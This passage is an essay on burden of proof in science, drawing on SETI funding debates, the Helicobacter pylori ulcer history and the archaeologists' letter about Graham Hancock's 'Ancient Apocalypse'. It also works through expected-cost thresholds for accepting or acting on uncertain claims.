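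A dedicated expedition would usually have a better chance of success, because the researchers could choose where to drill. But on these numbers, even a perfect search would have an expected value of only $10 million, half its cost. The other $10 million would have to come from by-products, such as a better record of the ancient climate. If the climate record is worth that much, climate scientists may want to drill anyway, and researchers can add the search for a civilisation to that expedition.

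False alarms can add to the cost of a cheap search. If there is a 10% chance that modern plastic contaminates the samples, and researchers would spend $1 million finding this out, the expected cost rises by $100,000. The search now has an expected loss of $50,000. Anyone who proposes a cheap search should therefore estimate how often it will raise false alarms.

### Who should pay?

In Loeb and Loncar (2022), an interview, Avi Loeb says that "extraordinary evidence requires extraordinary funding" and adds, "If you don't fund the search, you will not find anything." The Hill's *UFOs* (2023), an opinion piece, uses the same slogan in its title and accuses mainstream scientists of refusing to consider that strange objects near Earth might be alien technology.

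Loeb is right that people who refuse to pay for a search can't count the lack of discoveries as evidence against him. But his slogan would equally justify a search for Russell's teapot. To justify spending money on one search instead of another, he needs to show that it has a reasonable chance of finding something or that its by-products are valuable. He also exaggerates when he says that an unfunded search finds nothing, because the Pan-STARRS telescope found 'Oumuamua while looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth.

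Loeb compares the search for aliens with the Large Hadron Collider, which cost $10 billion and did not find some of the new particles that theorists had expected. But physicists also used the collider to look for the Higgs boson, and they expected to learn a lot whether or not they found it. We would rarely learn as much from a failed search for alien probes, because finding nothing usually leaves most of the possibilities open.

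Funding is also a separate question from whether Loeb has described the evidence or his colleagues fairly. A writer for Big Think criticised him for changing the subject to funding when the astronomer Jill Tarter objected to his comments about other scientists.

Politicians sometimes wrongly treat a hypothesis as unworthy of study because it sounds silly. In 1992 NASA was preparing a ten-year search for radio signals from other civilisations. Veggeberg, in *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*, reported that congressional staff blamed the search's political problems on the "giggle factor", because members of Congress could easily get into the newspapers by joking about little green men. The search began that October, but Congress ended it the following year.

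Senator Richard Bryan led the opposition. According to KQED, he told NASA's administrator that something in the agency's budget "doesn't pass the smell test". The Independent reported at the time that he called the search a "great Martian chase" and a waste of taxpayers' money. He also complained that it had not found any aliens. The search had run for only about one of its ten years, so the lack of a detection was very weak evidence that it would never find any.

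Bryan could still reasonably have preferred to spend the money on something else. The search cost about $12 million a year, less than a thousandth of NASA's budget, but a low cost doesn't by itself make a project worthwhile. The SETI Institute continued part of the search with money from private donors, who may simply have valued a discovery more than Congress did.

Kipping and Wright suggest that scientists were partly responsible for the cancellation, because people in the field had long made overconfident claims about alien life. If so, scientists who accept a hypothesis too early can make it harder for more careful colleagues to pursue it.

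### When one mistake is worse than the other

The harm from a wrong conclusion can also affect who has to prove what, which is why Pigliucci and Boudry distinguish prudential burdens of proof from evidential ones. In their example of food additives, scientists who only want to know whether an additive is harmful have no reason to prefer wrongly calling it harmful to wrongly calling it safe. For a regulator, approving a poison is worse than banning something harmless, so the regulator may require the manufacturer to show that the additive is safe.

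We can calculate how unequal costs change the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of acting on it if it is false, and *R* the cost of failing to act if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

If acting on a false hypothesis is as bad as failing to act on a true one, the threshold for acting is a probability of 50%. If ignoring a real fire is 999 times worse than leaving a building for a false alarm, people should leave when the probability of a fire is above 0.1%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%.

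The probability still matters. Pigliucci and Boudry warn that people who ignore it can use precaution to block almost anything, for example by demanding proof that mobile phones don't cause cancer without asking how likely it is that they do. The consequences of being wrong can be disputed too. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because wrongly disbelieving might lead to eternal damnation, but this assumes that a god would punish disbelief.

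For most unobserved civilisations, neither mistake would do much harm. A person who wrongly believes in an industrial species from the Jurassic will probably live much as before. Aliens may be different because of the publicity they attract. Centauri Dreams' *‘Oumuamua, SETI and the Media* suggests that the way newspapers treat any story about aliens could be a reason to demand especially strong evidence. Such coverage is a good reason to be careful about announcing a discovery, but it doesn't make aliens any less likely.

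### The bacteria that cause ulcers

The philosophers Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury argued in a 2008 paper, summarised in FutureLearn's *What is the Burden of Proof?*, that both sides of a dispute usually have an equal burden when they are trying to find the truth. They think unequal burdens are easiest to justify when people have an aim other than finding the truth. In one New Zealand case, police found marijuana in a man's pocket, but the court put protecting people's rights ahead of the truth and dismissed the charge because the search had been illegal.

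There are exceptions even when truth is the aim. Many countries make taxpayers prove claims about their income, because the taxpayers keep the records. In science, however, Dare and Kingsbury think treating one theory as the default can protect it from the scrutiny its rivals receive.

Dare and Kingsbury use the cause of stomach ulcers as their example. In the early 1980s doctors blamed excess acid. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was involved. Their 1988 double-blind trial compared antibiotics with the standard treatment, and the results supported their theory. The US National Institutes of Health did not accept until 1994 that doctors should normally treat ulcers with antibiotics. Dare and Kingsbury conclude that the medical profession had placed "too heavy a burden on the bacterial theory".

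Fischer instead uses the same example to argue that the early theory was worth pursuing but not yet acceptable, because much of the research at the time favoured acid as the cause. The two views are compatible if they apply to different dates. Doctors in 1983 had good reason to test the theory without believing it, but after the 1988 trial they had less justification for ignoring it. The physician Kimball Atwood has argued that the story of a stubborn profession is largely a myth, and that doctors changed their minds at a reasonable speed as the evidence came in.

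Defenders of lost civilisations can take some encouragement from this history, but their position is much weaker than Marshall and Warren's. The two doctors had found bacteria in patients before they asked anyone to change the treatment. They could also give antibiotics to some patients and not others and see who recovered, while claims about the Ice Age can't be tested with such a trial. Delay also did more harm in medicine, because patients went on suffering from ulcers that doctors could have cured.

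We remember the bacterial theory because it turned out to be right. To judge whether scientists generally set the burden too high, we would also have to count the ideas they correctly rejected. Dare and Kingsbury themselves say that doctors needn't interrupt their work to answer people who think apricot pips cure cancer, because the accepted view already has evidence behind it.

The closest parallel in archaeology is the excavators who reportedly stopped digging at Clovis layers. They could have dug a little deeper without believing in earlier people, and it would have taken little extra effort.

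### The archaeologists' letter

On 30 November 2022, the Society for American Archaeology wrote to Netflix and the production company about Hancock's series *Ancient Apocalypse*. It objected that Hancock attacked archaeologists, that Netflix called the series a "docuseries", and that Hancock's theory had long been associated with white supremacist ideas. According to the Society, stories about a lost civilisation that taught everyone else take credit away from the Indigenous peoples who built the monuments. The Society asked Netflix to add disclaimers and reclassify the series as science fiction.

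In its letter, the Society made partly an ordinary argument from missing traces, pointing out that archaeologists have investigated hundreds of Ice Age sites. The rest of the letter is mainly about the harm an error would do. If Netflix presents the story as fact and it is false, viewers will think less of Indigenous peoples' achievements and trust archaeologists less.

Hancock replied that the Society was trying to "smear by association" and that he was not responsible for other people's theories. He pointed out that the series never mentions race or white skin, and that none of the homelands he has considered is in Europe. His 1995 book *Fingerprints of the Gods* retold Native American myths about white-skinned, bearded gods who brought civilisation. The Society says that Spanish conquerors altered such stories for their own benefit. Hancock answers that scholars still disagree about this,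 and that many respected scholars treated the myths as authentic when he wrote the book.

He is right that the Society has to support its accusation of harm, and history provides some evidence for it. In the nineteenth century many Americans believed that a vanished race, not the ancestors of Native Americans, had built the great earth mounds of the eastern United States. President Andrew Jackson referred to this lost race in 1830 when he defended forcing Native Americans off their land. This shows that a false story about a lost civilisation can do serious harm, though it doesn't show how much harm Hancock's series has done.

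Presenting a story as fact has consequences, so the harm it could do can properly raise the standard of proof for presenting it that way. If wrongly crediting a lost civilisation is nine times worse than wrongly leaving it out, the threshold is 90%, rather than the 50% that would apply if the two errors were equally bad. But the harm doesn't change the probability that the civilisation existed. An archaeologist who thought the evidence made it 60% likely should still think so after learning that racists like the idea.

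A harm counts as a consequence of error in this calculation only if it depends on the story being false. Taking credit from the people who built a monument qualifies, because if someone else really had taught them, historians would be right to say so. Extremists could misuse a true story too, so the risk of encouraging them doesn't count here, but it is a reason for a broadcaster to tell the story carefully, whatever the evidence.

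The Society could have asked for a disclaimer without mentioning harm. Hancock says he has not proved that his civilisation existed, so a series that presented it as established fact would fail even the 50% standard. Currie recommends finding ways to stop the public from mistaking scientists' speculation for well-supported claims, and a notice that most archaeologists reject the hypothesis would do this. "Science fiction" is a less accurate label, because Hancock presents the story as possibly true. Even Colavito, a critic of Hancock, thought the Society's letter was ill-advised (*Graham Hancock Issues Response to Archaeology Associations Open Letter*).

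Setting the standard too high also has drawbacks. A profession could protect a mistaken theory by calling every challenge dangerous, and the public might then trust it less when it warned about a real danger. The risk is greatest if archaeologists cite the harm a television series might do as a reason not to investigate. Surveying the drowned land around Indonesia would not take credit from anyone and would probably teach archaeologists something about the people who lived there during the Ice Age, even if it found no sign of Hancock's civilisation.
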